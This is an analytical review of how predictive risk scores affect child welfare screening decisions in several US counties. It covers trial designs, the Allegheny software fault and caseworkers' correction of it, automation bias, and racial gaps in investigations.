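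The effect on the highest-risk children must have been fairly large to show up in a trial of this size. Suppose half of the referrals came with a score, so that the highest-risk fifth contained about 475 referrals in each group. If supervisors without the score placed 10 percent of those children in foster care, supervisors with it would have had to place about 14 percent for the difference to be statistically significant. The effects detected in small trials also tend to be overestimates, because an estimate that chance has pushed upwards is more likely to reach significance.

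More placements are not in themselves a benefit, since some of the extra removals may have been unnecessary. The fall in later referrals is more encouraging. Foster care may account for part of it, because people have less to report when a child is away from the parents. But the extra placements seem too few to explain the whole fall. Four more for every 100 children in the top fifth would be less than 1 for every 100 children overall, while later referrals among all the children would need to fall by two or three percentage points for the change to be statistically significant. Extra services should, if anything, have led to more reports, because more professionals see the family. Repeat referrals are still a weaker measure of harm than hospital visits.

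Repeat referrals in Larimer fell by an estimated 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true effects in the two counties could be the same.

Baron lists the Northampton paper as under revision for the Journal of the European Economic Association, so its estimates may still change. The Larimer estimates have already changed. In *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), the programme of an American Economic Association conference session, Grimon and Mills reported a 32 percent fall in hospital visits for injuries, but their latest figure is 21 percent.

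### A modest effect in Douglas County

Douglas County ran its trial before Larimer did. The trial was planned to run for a year from February 2019, with results expected in mid-2020, according to the web page *Douglas County Decision Aide* by the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the New Zealand research centre that developed the tool. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published their analysis of the trial in the Journal of Human Resources in 2025.

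All three also worked on the study of the Douglas transcripts, in which Eiermann and colleagues call the trial's impact unexpectedly modest. Teams with the score screened in slightly more high-risk referrals but were no less likely to close low-risk ones. The researchers suggest that workers may have been especially worried about closing the case of a child in danger.

The county randomly assigned whole teams, not individual referrals, to see the score. This makes the trial less precise than its number of referrals suggests, because the referrals that one team discusses share the same people and the same mood. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

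design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of referrals per meeting and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same meeting. The recorded meetings covered about five referrals each. If ρ was 0.1, the design effect was 1.4, and 1,000 referrals carried as much information as about 700 independent ones.

Assigning teams also means a family reported twice could fall into both groups. Larimer avoided this by keeping each household in the same group. Some Douglas teams lacked a score they should have had, because the software ran once a day at the close of business and never scored referrals that arrived after 5 pm. These gaps dilute the measured effect of access.

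Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman also planned to measure repeat referrals, foster care placements and how long decisions took, according to the American Economic Association. The pandemic complicates the first two measures. If the trial ended on schedule, it finished just before the pandemic began, so much of the follow-up fell when schools were closed and teachers saw fewer children. Baron and two co-authors found in 2020 that school closures reduced reports of maltreatment. This should have affected both groups alike, but it left fewer repeat referrals and placements to compare.

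Random assignment was still valuable because overall screen-in rates in Douglas fell by 8 to 10 percent between 2020 and 2025, while the agency was trying to correct the over-reporting of families of colour. In a simple comparison of the years before and after the launch, that fall might have looked like an effect of the tool.

### Morning and afternoon sessions

Haim and Vaithianathan's study of the western county is harder to interpret than it first appears. The county launched its tool on 16 December 2021, and only morning teams could see the score. Only 22,804 of the study's roughly 130,000 observations record which supervisor led the meeting, and the main regressions on tool use cover 6,845 observations.

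The basic difference-in-differences calculation is:

effect = (morning rate − afternoon rate after launch) − (morning rate − afternoon rate before launch)

After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was 11 in both sessions. The gap before the launch is unknown because unreliable timestamps made it impossible to tell which session had handled a referral. If the gap was already 11 points, comparing the two periods would show no effect. If it was 15 points, the tool would have lowered the morning rate by 4 points. Haim and Vaithianathan name difference-in-differences as their method in the abstract, but they write in their discussion of limitations that the timestamps made such a design "impossible to implement".

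The estimates therefore come from regressions that compare referrals with and without the tool, adjusting for differences such as the supervisor, the date, the allegation and the type of reporter. The results depend heavily on the comparison group, with tool use associated with more investigations in one sample and fewer in the other. Among 12,243 observations after the launch, teams screened in 46 percent of children when they used the tool and 39 percent when they did not. In the sample of 6,845, the rate with the tool was almost the same, at 45 percent, but the rate without it was 52 percent.

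Adding up the coefficients from the regressions with the most adjustments gives these changes in the screen-in rate, in percentage points:

| Risk category | Team used the tool | Tool was available |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Low | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +1.6 |

The second column is closer to the effect of access, because facilitators could choose whether to consult the score. The results in both columns suggest that the tool reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, but they differ for high-risk ones. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the effects did not extend to higher-risk referrals. In the availability regression, however, the change for high-risk referrals differs from that for very-low-risk ones by 8.5 points, with a standard error of 3.2. If the comparison is fair, this is reasonably strong evidence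 that availability moved decisions towards the score.

The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. In the abstract, Haim and Vaithianathan write that access reduced screen-ins of low-risk referrals, but in the results section they attribute the overall change mainly to "increasing screening rates for very low and low risk referrals". The coefficients support the abstract, and the authors may have meant that screen-out rates increased.

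Their claim that the tool moved families towards the less intrusive assessment track is weaker. Before any adjustment for supervisor, date or type of case, formal investigations of low-risk referrals fell by 16 points when teams used the tool, and less intrusive assessments rose by 2. After all the adjustments, formal investigations fell by about 1 point and less intrusive assessments by about 8, which is the opposite of the claimed shift.

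The evidence on children is no clearer. In one regression, use of the tool was associated with a repeat referral rate 3.2 percentage points lower within 720 days, but in a simple comparison of averages the rate was 5 points higher with the tool (56 percent against 51 percent). Removals within 75 days were more common when teams used the tool (0.36 percent against 0.13 percent), but these figures represent only about 16 and 10 removals. Teams may also have consulted the score more often in worrying cases, which would produce the same pattern even if the score had no influence.

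The researchers also tested whether the colour of the display mattered. The screen sorts scores into five categories, from green to red, so two children with almost equal predicted risk can appear in different colours. The researchers found no jump in decisions at most of the boundaries between categories. Moving from orange to red raised both screen-ins and formal investigations, as one would expect if workers treat red as a recommendation. But moving from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly reduced screen-ins. The tests covered two outcomes at four boundaries, so one or two jumps could easily arise by chance. Afternoon sessions offer a useful check because nobody could see the colour then, so any real effect of it should be absent.

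Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were largest in the first months and then faded, even though teams consulted the tool more often over time. The study suggests a small shift among low-risk referrals, but it cannot reliably estimate the size of that shift or establish what happened to children.

### Before and after in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's screeners all have to run the tool, so evaluators had to compare them with screeners of earlier years. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far decisions depart from it after the launch. A standard version is:

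Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Pₜ + β₃Pₜ(t − T) + εₜ

Yₜ is the outcome in month t, T is the month of the launch, and Pₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards. β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in the monthly trend. If accuracy jumps by 4 points and then falls by 0.2 points a month relative to the old trend, the gain is gone after 20 months.

The evaluators used two measures of accuracy. Screening in a child counted as accurate if the agency took further action after the investigation. Screening out a child counted as accurate if nobody referred the child again within two months. Accuracy rose for children who were screened in, but part of the gain later faded. Accuracy may have fallen slightly for children who were screened out. Screeners did not become significantly more consistent with one another, although consistency is one of the usual reasons for buying such a tool.

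The score cannot directly influence the first measure, because investigators never see it. But accuracy can rise in one group and fall in the other without any improvement in judgement. Imagine that screeners investigate 500 of 1,000 children and 200 of those need further action, which is 40 percent. They close the other 500, and 50 of those come back within two months. Now the screeners set a higher bar and also close the 100 least worrying investigations, including 20 children who needed action. If 15 of the 100 come back, the results change like this:

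| | Original bar | Higher bar |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 500 | 400 |
| Investigated and needing action | 200 (40%) | 180 (45%) |
| Closed | 500 | 600 |
| Closed and not referred again | 450 (90%) | 535 (89%) |

This resembles the pattern in Allegheny, but the screeners in the example learned nothing about the children. Better selection would be the more natural explanation if the share of children investigated had stayed the same, as it did in Larimer.

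The Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepts in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that an interrupted time series is weaker than a randomised trial. It had two peer reviewers examine the evaluation.

In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) examined a later version of the model together with the policy changes that accompanied it. They asked whether screeners investigated more of the higher-risk children, whether investigators then took action more often, and whether later referrals and removals fell. If the tool's score defines which children are at higher risk, the first question is nearly the same as whether screeners agree with the tool. In the county's own review, investigations shifted towards children with higher scores, which is evidence that the tool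 influenced decisions but not that it improved them.

The evaluators also treat removals differently from the Northampton study. In Allegheny, they counted a fall in removals as an improvement. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo interpret more placements of the highest-risk children as better targeting, and Haim and Vaithianathan suggest the same about the small rise in their county. Any of these readings could be right, and a removal rate alone cannot show which one is.

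### A comparison of 121 counties

Martin Eiermann's 2024 study used aggregate data from 121 counties to examine tools that agencies consult during investigations, after a referral has been screened in. It found about 1 percent fewer confirmations of maltreatment with the tools. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise the study as showing no clear effect on later assessments.

County averages can hide larger effects. If a tool influences a tenth of a county's cases, a 1 percent fall in confirmations overall would mean a 10 percent fall in those cases. The average also combines tools of different quality, including some that workers may rarely have opened. Agencies decide which cases to confirm, so a fall could mean that fewer children suffered abuse or that investigators recognised less of it. Because the study covers many counties, it depends less on one agency's peculiarities than the other studies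 do, but counties that buy predictive tools may also be changing their practice in other ways.

### Why might the results differ?

The settings differ in several respects at once:

| County | Who sees the score | Decision | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northampton | Supervisors | Which cases need closer scrutiny | More placements and services for the highest-risk children |
| Larimer | Teams of about six | Whether to investigate | Same share investigated, probably better selection |
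| Douglas | Teams | Whether to investigate | Slightly more high-risk referrals screened in |
| Western county | Teams of up to four | Whether and how to investigate | Probably fewer low-risk referrals screened in, fading with time |
| Allegheny | Screeners and supervisors | Whether to investigate | More accurate screen-ins, partly fading with time |

Chance may explain more of this variation than the table suggests. Larimer's estimate is compatible with investigations rising or falling by about 4 points overall, and modest effects found elsewhere fit within that range. Nobody has randomly varied the stage, the audience or the rules within one agency, so explanations based on them are largely conjecture.

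The stage of the decision is a plausible explanation. Hotline workers must apply a legal test to a new allegation, and a model built on past records gives them little information about it. A supervisor deciding how closely to follow a family has more freedom to respond to long-term risk, which is what these models estimate. Work after screening also has a lot of room for improvement. In another paper in the American Economic Association's programme, Baron and three co-authors estimate that an investigator one standard deviation more skilled than average lowers a child's chance of later maltreatment by about 20 percent if the child stays at home. But the 121 counties Eiermann studied also used their tools during investigations, and he found very little change, so the stage cannot be the whole explanation.

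Northampton's supervisors may also have found it easier to act on a score than Larimer's teams did. Larimer's decisions had to be unanimous, so a worker alarmed by a score of 20 had to persuade everyone else. Haim and Vaithianathan expect group discussion to protect against automation bias, which means following a tool even when other information shows it is wrong. Discussion could also lead a team to discount a useful warning. This too is conjecture, since no trial has compared individuals and teams using the same tool.

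Spare capacity could also matter, because an agency can act on a high score only if it has an investigator, a service or a foster home available. Northampton increased both services and placements for its highest-risk children, so it evidently had some room. Where the number of investigations is fixed, adding a high-risk family means leaving out another, and teams may resist that if both reports look serious. None of these studies measures spare capacity directly, but the western county could offer a test. On busy days its lead supervisor decides the leftover referrals alone, while on quieter days another team can discuss them later. If capacity matters, the score should influence decisions more on quiet days, although the different ways of deciding would complicate the comparison.

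Defaults may explain Allegheny's results, since a high score there leads to an investigation unless a supervisor intervenes. Haim and Vaithianathan propose that other agencies consider a similar default. They argue that a purely advisory tool may become superfluous, while a more forceful one needs a rule behind it. But Allegheny already had such a rule for its highest scores during the tool's early period, and part of the gain in accuracy faded anyway, so a default may preserve agreement with the tool without preserving the improvement in which cases are chosen for investigation.

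The role of time has more direct support, because evaluators saw effects fade in two counties, but both studies have weak designs and the reason for the fading is unknown. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have absorbed the tool's lessons or begun to disregard it, or that the model may have become less accurate. Either of the first two explanations could close the gap between the morning and afternoon sessions, but the benefit would remain only if workers had learned from the scores and applied the lessons in the afternoon too. Tracking the low-risk screen-in rate in each session month by month would help to distinguish the two, since the afternoon rate should move towards the morning's if workers had learned.

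### Who carried out the evaluations?

Developers and agencies both have reasons to want a tool to succeed. Allegheny County awarded the contract for its tool to Vaithianathan and colleagues and sought evaluators through a separate request for proposals. Formal evaluation began in 2015. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, both at Stanford University, were therefore separate from the developers, but the agency commissioned their evaluation. The study of Allegheny's racial gaps has three authors, two of whom helped develop the tool.

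The Douglas trial was more independent of the developers. They describe it as an independent evaluation in the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), and none of the three evaluators helped to build the tool. The county still controlled the random assignment and the data. Grimon and Mills relied on the developers for the randomisation in their trial and thank them and the agency for support and feedback, but a centre at Princeton University funded the research.

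Haim and Vaithianathan's study is the least independent by authorship, because Vaithianathan belongs to the centre that built the Allegheny and Douglas tools. Stanford Law School provided some of the funding. Allegheny County does not name Baron, Ghosh or Lombardo among its tool's developers. Baron has a separate project with Mills of the Larimer trial and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build Allegheny's tool. Such ties are common in a small field and are not evidence of bias.

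Favourable results are not concentrated in studies by the tools' developers. The most encouraging findings, from Larimer and Northampton, come from researchers who did not build the tools, while the study co-written by Vaithianathan, a developer, found small and fading effects. Bias from which agencies agree to be studied is harder to check. Researchers need an agency's cooperation to run a trial or read case notes, and an agency that doubts its tool may be less willing to cooperate. If so, the counties with the best evidence are also the ones where such tools are most likely to work.

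## Do caseworkers catch the tool's mistakes?

From August 2016 to February 2019, a software fault gave Allegheny County's screeners many wrong risk scores. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could open the records that the software had misread. Researchers obtained the correct scores and compared both sets with the screeners' decisions. Screeners often sent a family for investigation even when the fault had made its score too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and a high-risk flag displayed by mistake may have led to some unnecessary investigations.

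A mistake here means a miscalculated score, one that differs from the number the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to how much danger a child is in.

### How the scores went wrong

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, traced the main errors to database queries that wrongly returned 0 for counts and yes-or-no facts about a family. The fault affected families with something on record, since 0 was correct for the others, and it usually lowered their scores. Some scores were too high, presumably because the missing facts would have counted in the family's favour. A few differences in scores arose because the information changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different perpetrator.

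In a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) sorted 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 by type of error. In this period, a referral was flagged if a child's score for removal from home was 18 or more, and a supervisor had to approve closing a flagged case.

| Displayed score | No flag, correctly | Flag shown by mistake | Flag missing by mistake | Flag shown correctly | Total |
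|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 2,506 | 33 | 53 | 60 | 2,652 |
| Correct | 1,730 | 7 | 223 | 498 | 2,458 |
| Too low | 3,820 | 1 | 1,682 | 333 | 5,836 |
| Total | 8,056 | 41 | 1,958 | 891 | 10,946 |

Fewer than a quarter of the displayed scores were exactly right, although most of the others were close. More than half were too low. The flag was missing from 69 percent of the referrals that should have had one. It could be missing even when the displayed score was right, because the displayed score was the higher of two predictions and only the prediction of removal triggered the flag.

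### Decisions moved towards the correct score

Catching the tool's mistakes would mean little if screeners had ignored it, so both research teams first compared decisions before and after its launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the overall screen-in rate stayed near 45 percent but rose from 58 to 71 percent among referrals whose correct score called for a flag. Fogliato and colleagues selected referrals differently and found higher rates but a similar change. The rate rose from 65 to 77 percent for referrals that should have been flagged and fell from 61 to 49 percent for the rest, so the gap between the two groups grew from 4 to 28 percentage points.

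This comparison over time has no control group, but two checks support it. The relationship between scores and decisions was about the same in 2015 as in the first seven months of 2016, so there was no earlier trend in this direction. The shift also appeared among workers who had handled at least 500 cases in each period, so changes in staff don't explain it.

The flag itself seems to have made little difference. Most of the referrals that should have had one didn't, yet screeners sent them for investigation about as often as the correctly flagged ones. After adjusting for the correct score, the type of allegation, the month and the worker, Fogliato and colleagues found that the odds of investigation were about 20 percent lower when the flag was missing. For a referral with a 77 percent chance of investigation, that would lower the chance to about 73 percent. This is some of the best available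 evidence on the early default, and it suggests a small effect, although the fault did not affect cases at random.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the large shift among unflagged referrals. Most of these referrals still had fairly high displayed scores, which may have been enough to cause the shift. Screeners may also have learned from using the tool to pay more attention to a family's history in every case, whatever the score.

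### Scores that were too low

Screeners treated referrals with the same displayed score differently depending on whether it was correct, so they were not relying on that score alone. Among referrals with a displayed score from 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Screeners also chose to investigate around 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose correct scores were that low.

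The investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Investigators could not see the score. Among screened-in families with displayed scores in the same range, they accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were underestimated, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Fogliato and colleagues made a stricter comparison, between referrals with the same correct score. If screeners had fully corrected the errors, they would have investigated underestimated and correctly scored referrals at the same rate. But the odds of investigation were about 70 percent higher for the underestimated ones. Correcting the errors cannot by itself explain this difference. Families affected by the fault probably differed from other families in ways that even the correct score missed, which is plausible because the fault could only affect families with certain records.

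Part of the excess might also be an artefact. The researchers calculated the correct scores later, by which time an investigation could have added people and facts to a family's file. If those additions raised the recalculated score, the family's original score would wrongly appear to have been too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to affect scores as much as the faulty queries did. Comparing only the referrals in which a query had wrongly returned 0 would show how much these changes matter.

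### Scores that were too high

Screeners corrected overestimates much less than underestimates. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, adjusting for the displayed score, the allegations, the supervisor and other details. An investigation was 12 percentage points more likely when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely when the score was too high. Among referrals without a flag, overestimates made no detectable difference.

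One possible reason is that screeners would rather investigate a safe family than leave a child in danger. Cheng and Chouldechova also suggest that overestimates are harder to recognise. A score of 5 plainly conflicts with a file that lists six earlier investigations, but a screener who sees a score of 17 on a thin file may assume that the score reflects something she overlooked, because the tool draws on hundreds of data elements. The size of the errors could matter too, since the comparison counts a score one point too high the same as one ten points too high.

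Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern. As De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it, a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl looked at errors that officials had made in calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly low and to discount those that were mistakenly high. Professionals in both settings corrected errors in one direction more readily than in the other, and the direction probably depends on which mistake they fear more.

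The best evidence of automation bias in Allegheny County comes from the 41 referrals that displayed a flag by mistake. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the odds of investigation were about 2.4 times as high for these referrals as for similar ones without a flag (p = 0.02, above the 0.01 threshold they set). The investigated families in this group were also less likely than similar families to receive services or have an old case reopened. Both results would be expected if the need for a supervisor's approval had led to investigations of some harmless cases, but 41 referrals are too few to establish this.

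In the earlier paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners investigated 66 percent of all flagged referrals but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. They concluded that screeners could override the tool even when this required approval. The two findings are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Staff may have noticed that the wrongly flagged cases were less worrying than other flagged cases, and still have investigated more of them than they would have without the flag. If the earlier sample also contained about 40 wrongly flagged cases, the margin of error around the 57 percent would be about 15 points either way, so even the difference from 66 percent could be due to chance.

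### Did experience help?

Many of the screeners had learned the job before the county had a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether this was why they handled the tool's mistakes so well, and whether newer screeners would do the same. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 referrals and 76 workers. They classed 11 workers as senior, meaning that each had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. They classed 16 as junior, meaning that each had started after the launch and handled at least 300. They called the other 49 temporary, and this group handled a quarter of the referrals.

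Junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely than seniors' did. For otherwise similar referrals, the screen-in rate rose with each extra point on the displayed score by 0.8 percentage points among senior screeners and 1.1 among juniors. Between scores of 1 and 20, that is a rise of about 15 points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Seniors also screened in more referrals overall. At a score of 13, close to the average, their rate for comparable referrals was about 6 percentage points higher than juniors'. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, so seniors' referrals may have been more worrying in ways that the data don't record.

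The difference between seniors and juniors is weak evidence that people who learn the job with a tool come to depend on it. It is based on only 27 people, so a few individuals could strongly influence it. Temporary workers' decisions also followed the score no more closely than the seniors' did, although most of the temporary workers had less practice.

Closer agreement with the score does not prove that screeners relied on it more, either. In 2019, after the county had repaired the fault, the screen-in rate rose by 1.9 percentage points for each additional point on the score, about three times as much as during the fault. Screeners may have trusted the repaired tool more, but their decisions would have matched the score better even if they had never looked at it, because a correct score agrees better with the records they read. By then the county was also using the second version of the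 model, which takes the type of allegation into account.

Experience made no measurable difference to how well screeners corrected errors. Among unflagged referrals with the same score, the screen-in rate was higher when the score was an underestimate than when it was correct, by 14 percentage points for seniors, 15 for juniors and 14 for temporary workers. A gap of more than about 5 points between seniors and juniors is unlikely, given the precision of the estimates. For flagged referrals with overestimated scores, supervisors closed slightly more of the cases handled by senior screeners, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

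This suggests that access to the records matters more than having worked without a tool. All the screeners could look up a family's history in the county's database, and juniors worked in the same office as people who had done so for years. The result might differ in an agency where nobody remembers working without a score.

### Following advice that confirms one's own view

A screener who ignores a tool will appear to catch all its errors, but she will also get no benefit from its correct scores. Allegheny's screeners probably did not ignore the tool altogether, because their decisions shifted after the launch. They may, however, have accepted scores that matched their own impression and set aside the rest, which researchers call selective adherence. This protects against a wrong score when the screener's own view is right, but it also leads her to reject a correct score when she is mistaken.

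Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested this with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment, and did not follow the system blindly. The study found no effect of explanations on trust, but with 124 officers, half of whom saw explanations, it could easily have missed a benefit smaller than about half a standard deviation. In the Douglas County meetings described earlier, caseworkers also tended to look for faults in a score only when it surprised them.

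Selective adherence can also reflect prejudice. In an experiment on predictions of teachers' performance, participants did not generally follow a prediction that contradicted the other evidence. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. This tendency would be hard to detect from an agency's override rates, which could be the same for every group even if workers overrode correct scores for one group and wrong scores for another.

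People may also be poor judges of when a tool is wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which online participants used a risk assessment to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial. The participants predicted less accurately than the tool alone and could not effectively judge their own accuracy or the tool's. But unlike Allegheny's screeners, they were not professionals and had no database to consult.

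None of these experiments involved social workers. Wilkins and Benett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, compared 581 child and family social workers with ChatGPT on predictive questions about 12 anonymised referrals. They measured the accuracy of each separately, but not how social workers respond to ChatGPT's answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to give screeners wrong scores at random in real cases. An agency could do so in training, using old referrals with known outcomes, and tell participants afterwards which scores were wrong. It could include overestimates and underestimates of the same size to test whether overestimates are really harder to catch.

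### Errors that the file shares

The Allegheny fault was an unusually easy kind of error to correct, because it made the score disagree with records that the screener could read. Bias in the records themselves leaves no such disagreement. Suppose that d is the part of a family's record that reflects real danger, and b is the part that exists only because schools, clinics or the agency watched this family more closely than others. The file then shows f = d + b. The tool summarises the file, with a calculation error e, so the score reflects s = f + e. A screener who checks the score against the file sees the difference:

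s − f = e

The bias b has dropped out. Here are two families in equal danger, with each quantity expressed as a number of past incidents:

| | Real danger (d) | Extra surveillance (b) | File (f) | Calculation error (e) | Score reflects (s) | Visible gap (s − f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Biased record | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The tool's estimate of the danger is off by four incidents in both cases, but the screener can see only the first error. In the second case, the file appears to confirm the score, so reading it more carefully may make her more confident that the score is right.

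If the model does not use the new report, the report gives the caseworker some independent information. But one call is weak evidence of how dangerous the home will be over two years, and if the same school or clinic made both the old reports and the new one, the new one may have the same bias.

The type of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as identifying a fault in an aircraft, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Screeners have to make a forecast, and they can't look up whether a child will enter foster care. While the software fault lasted, they could check part of the forecast, because they could look up whether the family had been investigated before. The episode is therefore weak evidence that screeners could catch an ordinary bad prediction, where every input is correct but the child's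 future turns out differently.

Screeners corrected many individual decisions but never discovered the fault, which lasted two and a half years. The county could have noticed a warning in their decisions, because they were investigating nearly a third of the families with the lowest displayed scores. Regularly checking whether such families went on to receive services might have exposed the problem sooner. An agency needs information from outside its records, such as hospital data, to find bias in them.

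De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the model's inputs might have helped screeners notice the fault, since a zero next to a well-known family would look odd. They also warn that screeners might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records. The same danger would arise if an agency gave screeners a machine-written summary in place of the file, since they would have nothing to check it against.

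## Does a reviewed score narrow or widen racial and income gaps?

A risk score built on biased records could widen the gaps between groups even when a person reviews it, because reading a family's file more carefully does not reveal a bias in the file itself. The most detailed evidence comes from Allegheny County, where the gap in investigations between Black and white families narrowed after the county introduced its tool. Screeners would have widened that gap if they had simply followed the scores.

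### Which gap?

The simplest measure is the gap in raw rates, such as the share of Black children whom an agency investigates minus the share of white children. It doesn't account for how much danger the children are in. The gap at equal predicted risk is the same difference, measured only among children with similar scores. The gap in error rates is the difference between groups in how often the agency investigates a family needlessly or closes the case of a child in danger.

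A tool can narrow one of these gaps and widen another. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 referrals about children in group A and 1,000 about children in group B. A model rates 500 children in group A and 200 in group B as high-risk. Half of the high-risk children in each group are in danger, and none of the low-risk children are. The agency's decisions might change like this, in percent:

| | A, before | B, before | Gap | A, with tool | B, with tool | Gap |
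|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children investigated | 52.5 | 45 | 7.5 | 52.5 | 39 | 13.5 |
| High-risk children investigated | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Low-risk children investigated | 45 | 45 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Safe children investigated | 50 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Endangered children missed | 40 | 55 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Whether the tool looks fair depends on the measure. With it, the agency treats the two groups identically at each level of risk and makes fewer mistakes about both. But the raw gap between the groups almost doubles, because investigations shift towards high-risk children and group A has more of them. The gap in needless investigations also doubles.

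Comparing children at equal predicted risk also assumes that a score means the same thing in both groups. If schools and clinics watch group A more closely, its scores may overstate the children's risk. A child in group A with a score of 18 would then be safer than a child in group B with the same score, and investigating both groups at the same rate for that score would still be unfair to group A.

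### Before and after the Allegheny tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 that the county was free to close. They counted a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child and no Black child. About half of the referrals were Black, compared with 13.5 percent of the county's residents.

With a difference-in-differences design, they measured how much the gap between the Black and white rates changed after the launch. This shows the tool's effect on the gap only if the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. For removals, the researchers could relax that assumption. As a control group, they used the abuse referrals that the county must investigate whatever the score, and they subtracted any change in the racial gap there. The results, in percentage points, were:

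| Gap between Black and white referrals | Before the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated, raw rates | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Investigated, same score and similar referrals | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Investigated, scores of 18 to 20, similar referrals | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Child removed within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 |
| Child removed within three months, using the control group | 3.5 | −1.7 |

At the volume of referrals in the study, 3.3 points corresponds to roughly 135 investigations of Black families a year. The estimates for investigations are precise, but the removal estimate that uses the control group falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

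The timing only partly supports the conclusion. The gap in investigations narrowed sharply in the year the tool launched, then widened again, although the narrowing lasted among the highest-risk referrals. The researchers credit the high-risk protocol with much of the effect. A change in racial trends unrelated to the tool could have produced the same pattern only if it mainly affected high-scoring families, which is possible but less likely.

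It is harder to believe that the tool caused the full 1.9-point change in the removal gap. The tool can influence removals only by changing which families the county investigates. If it changed only as many investigations as the net change of 3.3 points implies, more than half of those investigations would have had to end in a removal within three months to shift the removal gap that much. Among all investigated referrals, 9 percent did. The tool may have swapped more families in and out of investigation than the net figure suggests, but something else may also have changed, such as the effect of the opioid crisis on white families. The researchers adjusted for allegations involving drugs, but this may not capture all of that effect.

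Other versions of the findings are less consistent. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, a 2024 summary, reports that the investigation gap for the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points, or 83 percent. In the version that the Journal of Policy Analysis and Management published in July 2026, the same gap fell by 65 percent, from 9.2 to about 3.2 points. The county's summary also reports that the removal gap fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points, but it measures that gap only among investigated referrals, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the published one. An unpublished 2022 analysis by the tool's developers, two of whom co-wrote the 2026 paper, found no statistically significant effect on the investigation gap. Because the results vary this much between analyses, they probably depend on choices of data and method.

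### Did the errors become more equal?

Rittenhouse and colleagues also measured two kinds of error as shares of all referrals. A false negative was a closed referral followed by a child's removal within six months. A false positive was an investigation without such a removal or, in a second version, without any confirmed allegation.

| Percent of referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
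|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 1.50 | 1.17 | 3.02 | 2.70 |
| False positives (no removal) | 37.0 | 35.6 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| False positives (nothing confirmed) | 21.7 | 17.8 | 24.8 | 20.2 |

Both kinds of error became less common in both groups, which is the paper's best argument that narrowing the gap did not harm children. But the gaps in error rates between the groups hardly narrowed. False negatives were 1.5 percentage points more common among Black referrals than among white ones, both before and after the launch. Because both rates fell, the rate for Black referrals went from twice the white rate to 2.3 times.

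A general decline in removals would also produce fewer false negatives, even if screening stayed the same. In the control group, the share of referrals followed by a removal within six months fell from 5.8 to 4.3 percent for white referrals and from 10.7 to 8.6 percent for Black ones. The paper's estimates for removals within three months show no such decline, so it is unclear how much of the drop in false negatives the decline explains. The fall in false positives is more convincing because false positives rose in the control group.

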